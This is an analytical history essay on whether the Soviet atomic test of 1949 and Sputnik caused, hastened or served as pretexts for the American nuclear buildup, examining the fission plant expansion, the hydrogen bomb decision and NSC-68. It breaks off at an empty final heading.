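# Nuclear shocks as causes or pretexts of the Cold War arms buildup

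## The two Soviet surprises and the claim about them

The Cold War arms buildup was the long expansion of American and Soviet nuclear and conventional forces that began in the late 1940s. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Each event was a shock, meaning a sudden public event that changes what people believe about a rival or a danger, and a steep American buildup soon followed each. A common account holds that the shocks set off these buildups. Many historians answer that Washington had already planned much of what followed, and that the shocks hastened it or helped justify it.

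The Soviet bomb of 1949 was a fission bomb, the kind the United States had dropped on Japan four years earlier. A fission bomb releases energy by splitting uranium or plutonium nuclei in a chain reaction. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse nuclei of heavy hydrogen. In 1949 it was still only a proposal, for a weapon perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The intercontinental ballistic missile, or ICBM, came later and could carry a warhead thousands of miles in minutes. Air Force Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (2005) adds that there was no defence against it, which was what frightened people most.

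In Washington the president settled questions about such weapons in the National Security Council, where he met the secretaries of state and defence, the head of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and other senior officials. The council numbered its papers, and NSC-68, a secret paper of April 1950, urged a large American rearmament. The fiscal year then ran from July to June, and the president sent Congress his budget in January for the year beginning that summer. Congress voted appropriations, which permit an agency to commit money. Outlays, the money spent, often came a year or more later because bombers and missiles take years to build. If the president needed money sooner, he could ask for a supplemental, an extra appropriation on top of the regular budget. Both shocks fell in the autumn, when one fiscal year was already running and officials were working on the next budget. A rise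 in spending the following year may therefore reflect decisions made before the shock.

### The bomb test of 1949

Moscow did not announce its test. Burr (2009), who edits declassified nuclear documents at the National Security Archive, writes that the Soviet leaders wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its weapons work. They did not know that the Americans could detect a test from a distance. On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive debris in its filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all caused by earthquakes and other natural events.

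Six days later the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, gave President Harry Truman a cautious memorandum. Its first hypothesis was an atomic explosion somewhere in Asia, according to History News Network's *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* (2019). American laboratories analysed more samples, the British flew their own sampling missions, and on 23 September Truman announced the Soviet test to the public. The test became a public shock because the White House chose to announce it, twenty-five days after it happened.

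American analysts had not expected a Soviet bomb so soon. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) traces how their forecasts became less accurate as they became more precise. In October 1946 the agency predicted that the first Soviet bomb would appear between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 its analysts gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the explosion, and, as Burr notes, again on 20 September, after laboratories had analyzed the debris. British intelligence had done somewhat better, with a forecast of January 1951.

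The mistake was largely about uranium. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little usable ore, and the analysts based the rest of the timetable on American experience. Yet they had evidence to the contrary. A source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, a metal that chemists can use to separate uranium from its ore. Total American calcium production was three to five tons a year. Steury reports calculations that the Bitterfeld shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts trusted the geological surveys and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

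Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that October, "I don't think we were taken by surprise", arguing that the estimate was off by only a few months. That was true of the earliest possible date, but the most probable date was badly wrong, as the senators pointed out to him.

The alarm was understandable because for four years only the United States had possessed the bomb, and American strategy had come to rely on it increasingly. Air Force intelligence now estimated that Soviet bombers could already hit the north-western United States and return, and could reach targets further east on one-way missions. This estimate was far too pessimistic. Burr puts the Soviet arsenal at only a handful of deliverable weapons as late as the end of 1951.

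The administration was calm in public. The *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949) recalled that the government had always expected other nations to develop atomic energy, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the same day that the event "makes no change in our policy". Both men had reason to reassure people, so the statements are weak evidence of what they intended. The administration could also have expected a Soviet bomb eventually and still have been unready for one in 1949.

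### Sputnik

Sputnik was a polished metal ball, 22 inches across and weighing 184 pounds, that circled the earth roughly every hour and a half and sent out a radio beep. The satellite itself was harmless, but the R-7 rocket that launched it was the prototype of a Soviet ICBM. The Soviets had flown the R-7 successfully on 21 August 1957 and announced the flight five days later, but that announcement drew far less attention than Sputnik did.

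This time the government was much better prepared than the public. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley 2017), a study in the CIA's own journal, shows that the CIA estimated in December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it that year. The minutes of the National Security Council's meeting on 10 October (National Security Council 1957) record that Allen Dulles, by then the CIA's director, told the president that the launch "had not come as a surprise".

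That is a little generous to the agency. In a 1958 review, which Ryan and Keeley quote, the CIA conceded that the estimates had described what the Soviets could do but had never predicted that they would do it. Officials also learned something from the launch. At the same council meeting, the deputy secretary of defence, Donald Quarles, said that Soviet skill in long-range rocketry was even more advanced than Washington had believed.

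The satellite alarmed the American public because people inferred that a rocket able to put it in orbit could also drop a nuclear warhead on an American city. Wilkinson, in *The Soviet Sputniks and American Fears about the Militarization of Outer Space*, finds newspapers making that connection within 48 hours. They were right that the rocket had enough thrust. But *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, explains that Soviet warheads did not yet fit the missile's nose cone and that Soviet engineers could not count on hitting a target. Secrecy added to the alarm, because most Americans knew little about their own country's missiles, including Atlas, the first American ICBM, which the Air Force had decided to build in 1954.

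President Dwight Eisenhower tried to separate the subject of satellites from that of missiles. In *The President's News Conference* (1957) of 9 October, he said that the satellite itself raised his apprehensions "not one iota", though he granted that the thrust of the Soviet rocket was important. He added that American ballistic missiles already had top priority within the government, while the American satellite had never had it. Few commentators were reassured. The Soviets launched a second Sputnik, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog, on 3 November. On 6 December, the rocket for the first American attempt to launch a satellite exploded on its pad.

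The extent of the fear beyond Washington and the newspapers is disputed. According to the Eisenhower chapter, the historian Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans did not panic and that politicians, journalists, defence firms and scientists, several of whom stood to gain, created the crisis.

### One event, or plans already made

Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, argues strongly for the power of a single event. The chapter was published in a volume from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Lehman calls Sputnik an "existence proof" that "revolutionary strategic consequences can result from catalytic events". The term "existence proof" comes from mathematics, where one example is enough to show that a kind of thing exists. Lehman therefore does not need to show that such events are common, and he says they are rare.

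Lehman grants that experts anticipated Sputnik and that the satellite had no immediate military use, but neither point undermines his argument. He attributes its impact to the circumstances of the launch. The United States had announced a satellite of its own and assumed it would be first. Officials belittled the Soviet feat and then failed to match it. The press and foreign governments read the launch as a sign of a coming military revolution and of a wider shift of power towards Moscow. He defines a "Sputnik-like event" as a sudden awareness of some large risk combined with the lack of any adequate response to it, and he lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that might produce one in the future.

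The consequences Lehman points to are the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency, the space agency NASA, federal money for scientific education and an accelerated programme of missile submarines. He notes that the American nuclear stockpile grew from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967.

The growth in the stockpile after Sputnik is the most striking evidence here but also the weakest, because the figures would look the same if the Pentagon had ordered every one of those weapons before October 1957. Lehman also wonders whether Sputnik would have had its effect if Washington had said in advance that both countries were about to launch, and had then quickly succeeded itself. If it would not have, the launch was only part of the cause, together with the American failures and the Soviet publicity that followed. Lehman's most useful claim for this question is that a sudden threat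 may generate resources and a will to act that would otherwise have been lacking. Evidence can bear on this claim about what would have happened without the event.

Sceptics start from the order of events. Gainor (2014) complains in *Embattled Heavens, ICBMs and Beginnings* that the controversy over Sputnik has obscured Atlas, a missile programme three years older than the satellite. If the missiles America deployed around 1960 resulted from decisions made in 1954, Sputnik cannot have caused those decisions. The same reasoning applies to the Soviet test of 1949 wherever officials had already asked for more bombs.

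This argument is easily confused with the claim that Sputnik was no real surprise. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the story of total surprise a myth and describes the American satellite effort as level with the Soviet one. But it also credits the public outcry with the creation of NASA and the research agency, and with billions of dollars for education. Even if officials foresaw Sputnik, it could still change what Congress would pay for.

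### Cause, accelerant and pretext

Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "cause," "accelerant," and "pretext." An event is a cause of a buildup if the buildup, or some stated part of it, would not have happened in the period without the event. It is an accelerant if the buildup would have come later without it. It is a pretext if people used it to justify a buildup they wanted for other reasons.

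An event can be both a pretext for a decision and its cause, because "pretext" describes someone's motives and "cause" describes what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a fire chief has wanted a second engine for years, mainly to keep his crew from leaving for a bigger town, and the council always refuses. Then a warehouse burns. The old engine handles the fire well, but the chief shows photographs of it at the next meeting, and the frightened council buys the second engine. The fire was his pretext, but it also caused the purchase, because without it the council would have refused again. If the council had already budgeted an engine for the following year and the fire led it to buy early, the fire would only have accelerated the purchase.

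Eleven days after Sputnik, Eisenhower told his science advisers that people were alarmed and that "perhaps this alarm could be turned to a collective result", by which he meant greater respect for science.

The same chapter on Sputnik reports that he also accepted more defence spending than he thought necessary. This is better evidence that the shock was a cause than the first case, in which he used it for something he wanted anyway.

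Four checks help to sort one kind of case from another.

1. What had officials planned before the shock? An earlier plan for the same weapons, in the same numbers, counts against calling the shock a cause. But military staffs write many plans that nobody ever pays for.
2. What had Congress funded before it? Appropriations are stronger evidence than plans, because someone had to win an argument to get them.
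3. What changed afterwards, beyond the plan? A timing shift means reaching the same planned total sooner, and a level shift means ending with a larger one. Other events can produce either. The Korean War began only ten months after the Soviet test.
4. What did officials say in private? This is the best guide to motive, though private records need care too. The minutes of 10 October 1957 have Eisenhower declaring that "we have a plan--a good plan" and would stick to it. He was telling the people in the room how to answer Congress and the press.

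## Planning papers of 1948 to 1950: atomic bomb production and the hydrogen bomb

Within five months of announcing the Soviet test, Truman made two decisions about nuclear weapons. In October 1949 he approved new plants to make more fission bombs, and on 31 January 1950 he ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb. Both decisions followed the Soviet test, but they had largely different origins. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed services, had asked for the extra fission bombs in May 1949, three months before the test. They had made no such request for a hydrogen bomb before the test, and Truman seems not to have known then that one was possible.

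### The request for more fission bombs

The United States started with very few bombs. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the hydrogen bomb, puts the 1946 arsenal at about nine. Early in 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the new civilian agency that made the weapons, had parts for perhaps seven bombs, none fully assembled. The AEC warned Truman that this was too few. It solved the operating problems of the plutonium reactors at Hanford, in Washington state, decided to build two more, and raised the output of enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee.

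In the spring of 1948 the AEC tested improved bomb designs in the Sandstone series at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. The designs worked, and the AEC was able to double its small stockpile. After the crisis over the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, the AEC decided to add a third gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. Such a plant enriches uranium by forcing it, as a gas, through porous barriers that the lighter, fissile atoms cross slightly faster. American officials were therefore expanding production in response to Soviet behaviour well before they knew of any Soviet bomb.

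Much of this record omits the numbers of bombs, though the dates and dollar amounts are clearer. Hewlett and Duncan (1972) explain in *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history, that they saw all the evidence on weapon requirements but that secrecy rules kept the figures out of their book.

On 8 April 1949 Truman approved a production level for the AEC. On 26 May the Joint Chiefs concluded that they needed far more bombs than the AEC's plants could produce. To make them, the AEC would have to build a fourth diffusion plant at Oak Ridge and rework one of the new reactors at Hanford.

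Truman called the proposal a "sharp acceleration" of the programme in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)*, a letter of 26 July 1949. Building the plants would cost $300 million by a conservative estimate, and running them would cost about $60 million a year. The budget contained no money for either. The military wanted to reach its new targets by 1 January 1956.

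The letter shows that Truman was considering the expansion five weeks before the Soviet test but had not agreed to it. He appointed a special committee of Secretary of State Acheson, Secretary of Defence Louis Johnson and the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, and asked them whether the expansion was necessary. He wanted to know how much security the extra money would buy, compared with carrying on as before, and whether the timing made sense when the budget was tight and the AEC was still developing a smaller, lighter bomb. He also asked how other countries would react to such a visible effort, and what would happen if he cut other parts of defence to keep total spending level. These questions read like real doubts, though a president who had already made up his mind might also want the answers on file.

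The committee's staff had a draft ready by 14 September, when the AEC's commissioners discussed it. By then most of the officials who knew about the radioactive samples believed that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The news was still secret, so the draft could make only one "cryptic" acknowledgement of the test, according to Hewlett and Duncan. They add that the test had nonetheless given the proposal "an impressive new argument". The existing argument was entirely military. Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, told the commissioners that the conclusion came from the Defence Department alone, and that neither the State Department nor the AEC had seen the evidence behind it.

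Lilienthal accepted the new plants but had hoped for a joint judgement on how many bombs the country needed. Johnson refused, arguing that the AEC was the "producer" of weapons and should not help the "consumer" decide what to order. On 5 October Lilienthal reluctantly agreed to let the report go forward largely unchanged. The committee submitted it on 10 October, and Truman approved the expansion later that month.

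Meanwhile, on 28 September, Lilienthal had told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress supervised the AEC, that the commission would need up to $30 million for waterworks to run the new Hanford reactor and up to $350 million for the Oak Ridge plant. That was about a quarter more than the July estimate, but the Soviet test had not enlarged the plan, since the plants were essentially those that the Joint Chiefs' request of May had required.

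### Truman declines to ask for money

The AEC wanted Truman to request a supplemental appropriation so that it could start signing contracts. In the first week of October it learned that he would not. Congress was about to finish its session, and Truman thought a last-minute request was bad tactics. He also feared that it would make the public think his administration was reacting more strongly to the Soviet bomb than it was. Wilson and his deputy warned that it was dangerous to start building on the basis of informal and confidential promises from Congress, and the commissioners were still arguing about it on 10 October.

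This counts against the view that the administration used the Soviet test as a pretext for building more bombs. Truman had an excellent opportunity to ask for the money but did not take it, because asking would have made him look alarmed.

The AEC used the occasion more freely, to argue against a condition Congress had recently attached to its funds. The condition forbade the AEC to start building anything before it had accurate estimates of the total cost. The AEC's director of production said that contractors who used to begin with 15 per cent of the plans complete would now have to wait for 80 per cent of the drawings, and that one plant would start at least five months late. Lilienthal told the Joint Committee that lifting the condition would do more good than any dramatic declaration, but he persuaded few members.

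The committee's chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, wanted to do much more than speed up the existing programme. To make his case, he read into the record a letter he had sent to Johnson on 14 July, more than six weeks before the Soviet test. In it he assumed that strategic bombing with nuclear weapons was the country's first line of defence, and argued from this that the country could never have enough atomic bombs. His staff director, William Borden, added that since the war the United States had spent no more than a thirtieth of its military budget on nuclear weapons.

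AEC officials looked for measures to propose. Gordon Dean, one of the five commissioners, believed that the agency was "in an unusual state of readiness", but he expected Congress and the public to demand specific proposals. On 26 September each division head offered some: more scientists for weapon design, more uranium ore from the Belgian Congo and Colorado, and faster work on the diffusion plant the AEC had already begun planning after the Berlin crisis. Hewlett and Duncan write that the session was in some respects "merely an exercise". Two days later General Kenneth Nichols, who ran the armed forces' own nuclear weapons project, saw little advantage even in bringing forward the next bomb test, due in early 1951.

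For fission bombs, those who doubt that the Soviet test caused the expansion are mostly right. The military had chosen the plants and the target date before the test, and the president approved much the same list afterwards. The test may still have secured his approval. Truman's questions in July reflected a worry about money, and without the test he might have trimmed the plan or put it off until the next budget. In that case, the test sped up the expansion. Little in the record suggests that he would have refused it for good.

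### The hydrogen bomb before the Soviet test

The physicists Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi discussed a hydrogen bomb over lunch early in 1942. The weapon, which its designers called the Super, was to be fuelled by deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses only at hundreds of millions of degrees. By February 1944 the theorists at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico, had run into trouble because deuterium appeared to lose heat too fast to ignite. Adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, would lower the ignition temperature. But the only practical way to get tritium in quantity is to make it in a reactor, using neutrons that could have made plutonium instead. A large hydrogen bomb programme would therefore compete with the fission programme for the same reactors.

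Galison and Bernstein trace how the scientists' views changed over the next five years. In September 1945 a panel that included Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, advised against developing the Super. Arthur Compton, a member, wrote that the panel's members would rather lose a war than win it by such means. A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 found that the Super would probably work but would use up a considerable part of the country's atomic resources. In February 1947, after talks with Moscow on international control failed, the AEC decided to take the next steps. The following month its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by Oppenheimer, apparently agreed to give the work a low priority. Oppenheimer expected a full analysis between 1952 and 1967.

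Los Alamos accordingly did very little work on the Super. Teller later counted three senior physicists who had worked on it between 1947 and 1949, for a combined eleven months, with two or three assistants doing calculations for a full year. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had laid out the main computation but could not run it until John von Neumann finished building a computer at Princeton. The most active part of the programme was the "booster", a fission bomb with a little deuterium and tritium in its core to increase the blast. Los Alamos planned to test it in 1951, which would show whether some of the reactions needed for the Super worked.

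In late July 1949, Lilienthal assured the military that theoretical studies were going on at "a pace which does not interfere seriously with more urgent elements" of the laboratory's work. On 23 August, six days before the Soviet explosion, Teller listed subjects for a coming meeting on weapons and put the hydrogen bomb last.

### The call for a "quantum jump"

Five weeks later Lewis Strauss, a banker, reserve admiral and AEC commissioner, began dictating a memorandum to his colleagues. He argued that the United States had held absolute superiority in atomic weapons until 23 September, but now had only a relative lead, which was bound to shrink. He believed that only a "quantum jump" in technology, by which he meant the Super, could restore absolute superiority. He had in mind an effort on the scale of the one that had produced the first atomic bomb.

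Strauss's colleagues were not ready to discuss it. On 5 October, after a long meeting about construction schedules for the fission plants, he sent Lilienthal a copy and went to lunch with Sidney Souers, the National Security Council's secretary. Strauss asked whether the president knew about the hydrogen bomb, and Souers thought he did not. Souers later found that Truman seemed to know nothing of it but was immediately interested and wanted Strauss to bring the question to the White House quickly.

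That November, Strauss (1949) claimed in a covering note, *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, that his memorandum had started the debate. The memorandum was important, but others reached the same idea without him. On 6 October the Berkeley chemist Wendell Latimer pressed it on Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, who until then had paid the Super little attention. Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez flew to Los Alamos that night to consult Teller. They learned that nobody could yet say whether the weapon would work. They could, however, usefully promote a reactor to make tritium, and they went on to Washington to do so.

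Over lunch on 10 October, they told McMahon that the Soviets might be ahead, and said they feared for the first time that America could lose a war. Their evidence was thin. They pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was a leading authority on light elements, and reasoned that a country far behind in fission bombs had every incentive to try for a larger weapon first. McMahon was soon repeating the warning to the AEC as his own.

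Two groups, one in Washington and one in California, settled on the same neglected weapon within a week or so, which suggests that the Soviet test mattered more than any one man's campaign. Oppenheimer gave a less flattering explanation in a letter of 21 October to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow adviser. Congress, he wrote, had been trying "to find something tangible to chew on ever since September 23rd", and had now found it. He doubted that "the miserable thing" would work, or that anyone could get it to a target "except by ox cart".

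Los Alamos had a more practical reason to reconsider its plans. Its associate director, John Manley, told the staff on 13 October that their programme had assumed no Soviet bomb before 1952, a year after the booster test. He concluded that the laboratory knew too little about Soviet work to rely on any timetable and should go as fast as its resources allowed. Manley later opposed the Super, so he was not raising the alarm about the schedule to promote it.

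### The advisers' case against it

Eight of the nine members of the General Advisory Committee met in Washington at the end of October. They estimated that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a working Super within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949), but none of them would endorse such an effort.

Some of their reasons were technical. Nobody could tell whether a design worked without building and exploding it, and the first several attempts might fail. It was also unclear whether a Super would destroy a given area more cheaply than fission bombs. But their main objection was to the weapon's purpose. Once the designers had solved ignition, they could make the bomb as large as they liked by adding cheap deuterium, and nothing smaller than a great city would be a suitable target. Six members wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally.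 They argued that if the Soviets built one anyway, America's large stock of fission bombs would be an adequate reply. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but tied renunciation to an invitation to other nations to make the same pledge. They thought American instruments would very probably detect a test by any nation that broke the pledge.

Lee DuBridge, a physicist and one of the six, set out the arithmetic in December. The area that a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy flattens about 100 times the area. DuBridge thought thirty fission bombs would do just as well as one Super against any realistic target. Each Super would take the fissile material of four fission bombs, and making its tritium would occupy reactors that could have produced four more, so one Super would mean eight fewer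 fission bombs. Allowing for the extra time and effort, he judged that the Super would destroy only two or three times as much area as fission bombs for the same resources.

McMahon had already used similar figures to argue the opposite. In November he wrote to Truman that one Super might scorch 1,000 square miles and that 143 fission bombs might do the same, and he asked where the moral difference lay. The question was fair, since the committee was recommending more fission bombs. In the same report, the committee complained that production of fissile material might be too low and urged the AEC not to dismiss new plants merely because they were expensive.

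The committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947. Yet after the Soviets exploded a bomb and others demanded a crash programme, it recommended in effect no programme at all. Galison and Bernstein complain that its members never explained the change. Oppenheimer had told Conant on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, and nine days later he signed the majority's statement that nobody should ever produce it. Several participants credited Conant with persuading the others. Conant also wanted a larger conventional army in Europe and feared that the Super would become a substitute for one.

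### From a divided commission to the president's order

The AEC's five commissioners could not agree either. Lilienthal (1949) sent the president their joint memorandum on 9 November, in *Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman*. He, Sumner Pike and the physicist Henry Smyth advised against developing the hydrogen bomb at that time. Strauss and Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control first, and to develop the bomb if that failed and the Defence Department agreed.

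All five accepted that the Soviets could probably build a Super in about the same time as the Americans, at least three years, but they drew different conclusions from this. Dean thought that renouncing the weapon would offer Moscow a monopoly, which would frighten Western Europe and have no good effect on the Kremlin. Smyth doubted that a Super would give the United States any military advantage, even if the Soviets had one. He added that a decision against the weapon was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Lilienthal worried that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as a cheap substitute for other kinds of strength.

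The commissioners also told Truman that he had to decide soon, because leaks and inflammatory speeches would shape the public discussion if he did not speak first. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee had just come back enthusiastic from a visit to Berkeley and Los Alamos, and McMahon planned to call the full committee together within weeks.

On 23 November the Joint Chiefs formally advised that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They had come to this view late, and a week earlier Robert LeBaron, the Pentagon's chief link with the AEC, had admitted to Manley that military analysts had still not thought deeply about how they would use the bomb. In a January paper, the Joint Chiefs estimated that developing a single weapon to find out whether it was feasible would cost $100 million to $200 million. Truman said that the paper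 "made a lot of sense".

Truman again turned for advice to Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal, who had also reported on the fission plants. Johnson supported the hydrogen bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's view decided the matter. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer and come away baffled, asking an associate how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. The three recommended going ahead, at least as far as a test, and took their report to Truman on 31 January 1950 in a meeting that lasted seven minutes.

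In his public statement, Truman directed the AEC "to continue its work" on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue", perhaps to protect the AEC from the charge that it had been idle. Truman did not mention that he had also ordered a wider review of policy, which led to NSC-68.

### Whether the order needed the Soviet test

LeBaron thought the argument over the Super made no sense. He told Manley that there had been a programme all along and that speeding it up "would have been a normal course of action anyway". This is the best version of the claim that the Soviet test merely hastened the hydrogen bomb. The claim has some merit, because the AEC had authorised the research and the advisers had approved it for more than two years. The 1951 booster test would have given the theorists results to work from, and someone would surely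 have asked the president for a larger programme eventually.

But work on the hydrogen bomb had little momentum, because senior physicists had spent a total of only eleven months on it over three years. Before September 1949 the military had not said it wanted the weapon, and Teller had given up hope of a vigorous programme. Officials would normally have raised the matter after Los Alamos had results to show, but Truman gave his order before Ulam had run his main calculation.

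Congressional pressure also predated the Soviet test. The Joint Committee had often pushed for larger programmes than Truman wanted, without success. On 29 September it considered 23 ways to strengthen the nuclear arsenal, including an all-out effort on the hydrogen bomb. By January McMahon was passing on a warning that at least one Democrat on the committee would speak out on the Senate or House floor unless the president endorsed the project. At the last meeting of the three advisers, Johnson urged haste because "the heat was on in the Congress". In July McMahon had wanted more nuclear weapons but could not compel the president to build them. After the test he had a frightened public and several famous physicists on his side. The test was partly a pretext for him, but it also helped to bring about the decision and did not merely hasten it.

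The Klaus Fuchs espionage case, which people often associate with the hydrogen bomb, came too late to explain the January order. Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who had worked at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 and attended the conference on the Super, had been passing secrets to Moscow. According to Galison and Bernstein, Truman learned of this on 1 February, the day after his announcement. The physicist Herbert York later wrote that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal already knew on 31 January, but Galison and Bernstein found no contemporary evidence for this and a good deal against it.

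On 10 March Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing hydrogen bombs, without waiting for scientists to establish that they could build one. This time, fear of what Fuchs had given away contributed to the decision, as did a bleak new assessment of what atomic bombing could achieve in a war. Oppenheimer had told a meeting of officials in February that the Soviets were "marvelous indeed" if they had made progress with Fuchs's information. He doubted that Fuchs had known anything useful, since there was so little to know in 1946.

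The Soviet test was a cause of the order that Truman gave in January 1950. Galison and Bernstein call the order "virtually inevitable", given Truman's inclinations, his concern about Congress and the public, and his trust in Acheson. This is persuasive for January 1950, when four months of lobbying had left Lilienthal almost the only senior official opposing the weapon. But it does not follow that the order was inevitable in August 1949, when Truman had never heard of the Super and its keenest advocate put it at the bottom of his list.

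Over a longer period, the early Soviet test seems to have hastened the American decision on the hydrogen bomb more than caused it. If the first Soviet bomb had come in 1952 or 1953, as Los Alamos and the CIA had expected, Strauss could have made the same argument then, with the booster results available. By that reasoning, the early test brought the decision forward by three or four years at most, and by less if the Korean War had still broken out in 1950 and frightened Washington in the same way.

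How much sooner the weapon itself arrived is harder to judge, because it depended on a new design idea, which Truman could not order as he could money and reactors. By the middle of 1950 Ulam's calculations had shown that Teller's original design would be extremely difficult to ignite. Ideas from Ulam and Teller led to a workable approach at Los Alamos only in early 1951, and the United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952. Having more good physicists working on the problem probably brought the solution sooner, though recruitment was slow at first. Hans Bethe, whom Teller badly wanted, refused in February 1950 on moral grounds and agreed to consult only after the Korean War began.

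### The production expansion of October 1950

The scale of spending changed when the Korean War began in June 1950. The *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress* of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) records that all the AEC's plants ran at full capacity during 1950, so any large increase in bombs meant building more plants. On 8 August Truman ordered the AEC and the Defence Department to study how to raise the output of fissile material. Their joint working group proposed a new gaseous diffusion complex, which the AEC later built at Paducah in Kentucky, and three more reactors for the Savannah River plant in South Carolina, which would make tritium as well as plutonium.

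Truman approved the plan on 9 October 1950, in the fourth month of the Korean War and almost exactly a year after the special committee had sent him its report on the fission plants. It would cost about $1.4 billion, as much as all the facilities the Army had built for the wartime bomb project. That was more than twice the combined cost of the 1949 expansion, which came to about $380 million by Lilienthal's figures, and of developing a first hydrogen bomb, which the Joint Chiefs had put at $200 million at most. American troops were then pursuing a beaten army into North Korea, and China had not yet entered the war, so Truman can hardly have meant the new plants for the fighting there.

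## Budget records of 1950: NSC-68 before and after the Korean War

NSC-68, the review that Truman ordered along with the hydrogen bomb, was written by officials who wanted to raise military spending from about $13 billion a year to between $35 billion and $50 billion. Truman received the paper on 7 April 1950, and over the next eleven weeks his administration asked Congress for an extra $350 million. North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June, and by 1 December Truman had asked for another $28.5 billion for the armed forces.

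### The drafting of NSC-68

The National Security Council had already asked on 5 January for a report comparing the country's commitments with its military power. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, an official history (Poole, 1998), traces that request to the Soviet test and the Communist victory in China the previous autumn. On 31 January, Truman replaced the request with an order for Acheson and Johnson to re-examine American aims and war plans in light of the atomic bombs the Soviets probably had and the hydrogen bomb they might build.

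Acheson gave the work to Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff. For six weeks Nitze chaired a group of officials from the State and Defence Departments. The Joint Chiefs' representative, Major General Truman Landon, began with an optimistic view of the military balance that suited the existing budget. Nitze's staff disagreed, and the officers came to agree with them.

In a 1993 lecture, printed alongside NSC-68 in Nitze and Drew (1994), Nitze recalled that the senior officers had hoped for only a few more air groups and ships and a couple of divisions, and could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. If he remembered correctly, the diplomats had to persuade the generals to ask for a huge budget, and the generals did not use the Soviet bomb to get one they had long wanted.

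Johnson had promised Truman that he would hold military spending to $13 billion. When the group tried to brief him on 22 March, in a meeting that lasted fourteen minutes, he refused to hear its conclusions and accused the State Department of already writing a press release about them. He signed the paper two weeks later anyway, after the Joint Chiefs and the heads of all three services had endorsed it.

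### The argument and the year 1954

Nitze's group argued that the Soviet leaders sought to dominate the world and saw the United States as the main obstacle. The group considered four courses. It argued that carrying on as before would mean gradually withdrawing from Europe and Asia as Soviet strength grew, and that isolation would leave the country to face a stronger enemy alone. It considered a preventive war morally repugnant and believed the United States could not win one quickly. It therefore recommended the fourth course, a rapid buildup of the armed forces, together with more aid to allies, civil defence, covert operations and higher taxes.

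Much of this had appeared in NSC 20/4, a council paper of November 1948 that described the same hostile Soviet aims and called for military readiness. Nitze's group wrote that the threat had the same character but was "more immediate than had previously been estimated", chiefly because of the Soviet bomb.

They measured that immediacy with a CIA forecast that the Soviets would have 10 to 20 bombs by mid-1950, 25 to 45 a year later and 200 by mid-1954. American planners assumed that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs would reach their targets, so with 200 bombs the Soviets could expect to hit about 100 targets in the United States. The group thought this would seriously damage the country, and called the day the Soviets reached 200 bombs a "critical date".

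Until then, they believed, the threat of American retaliation would probably deter an attack. Once both sides had large stocks, striking first would bring such an advantage that Moscow might be tempted to do it. The United States would also be less able to protect Western Europe by threatening to use its bombs. The group concluded that America needed better air defences, more atomic weapons and much larger conventional forces. A substantial increase took two or three years in peacetime, so the work had to begin at once.

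Nitze later denied that NSC-68 had predicted a war in 1954, and the text supports him. It describes a disastrous situation that "might arise in 1954 on a continuation of our present programs".

The drafters overestimated the danger. By Burr's account, the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951. The drafters also credited them with 175 divisions, but Nitze said intelligence analysts later found only a third of these at full strength. Without the Soviet atomic test, the drafters could still have pointed to those divisions and to China, but they would have had no critical date and much less reason to argue that American bombs would soon stop protecting Europe.

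### A paper without a price

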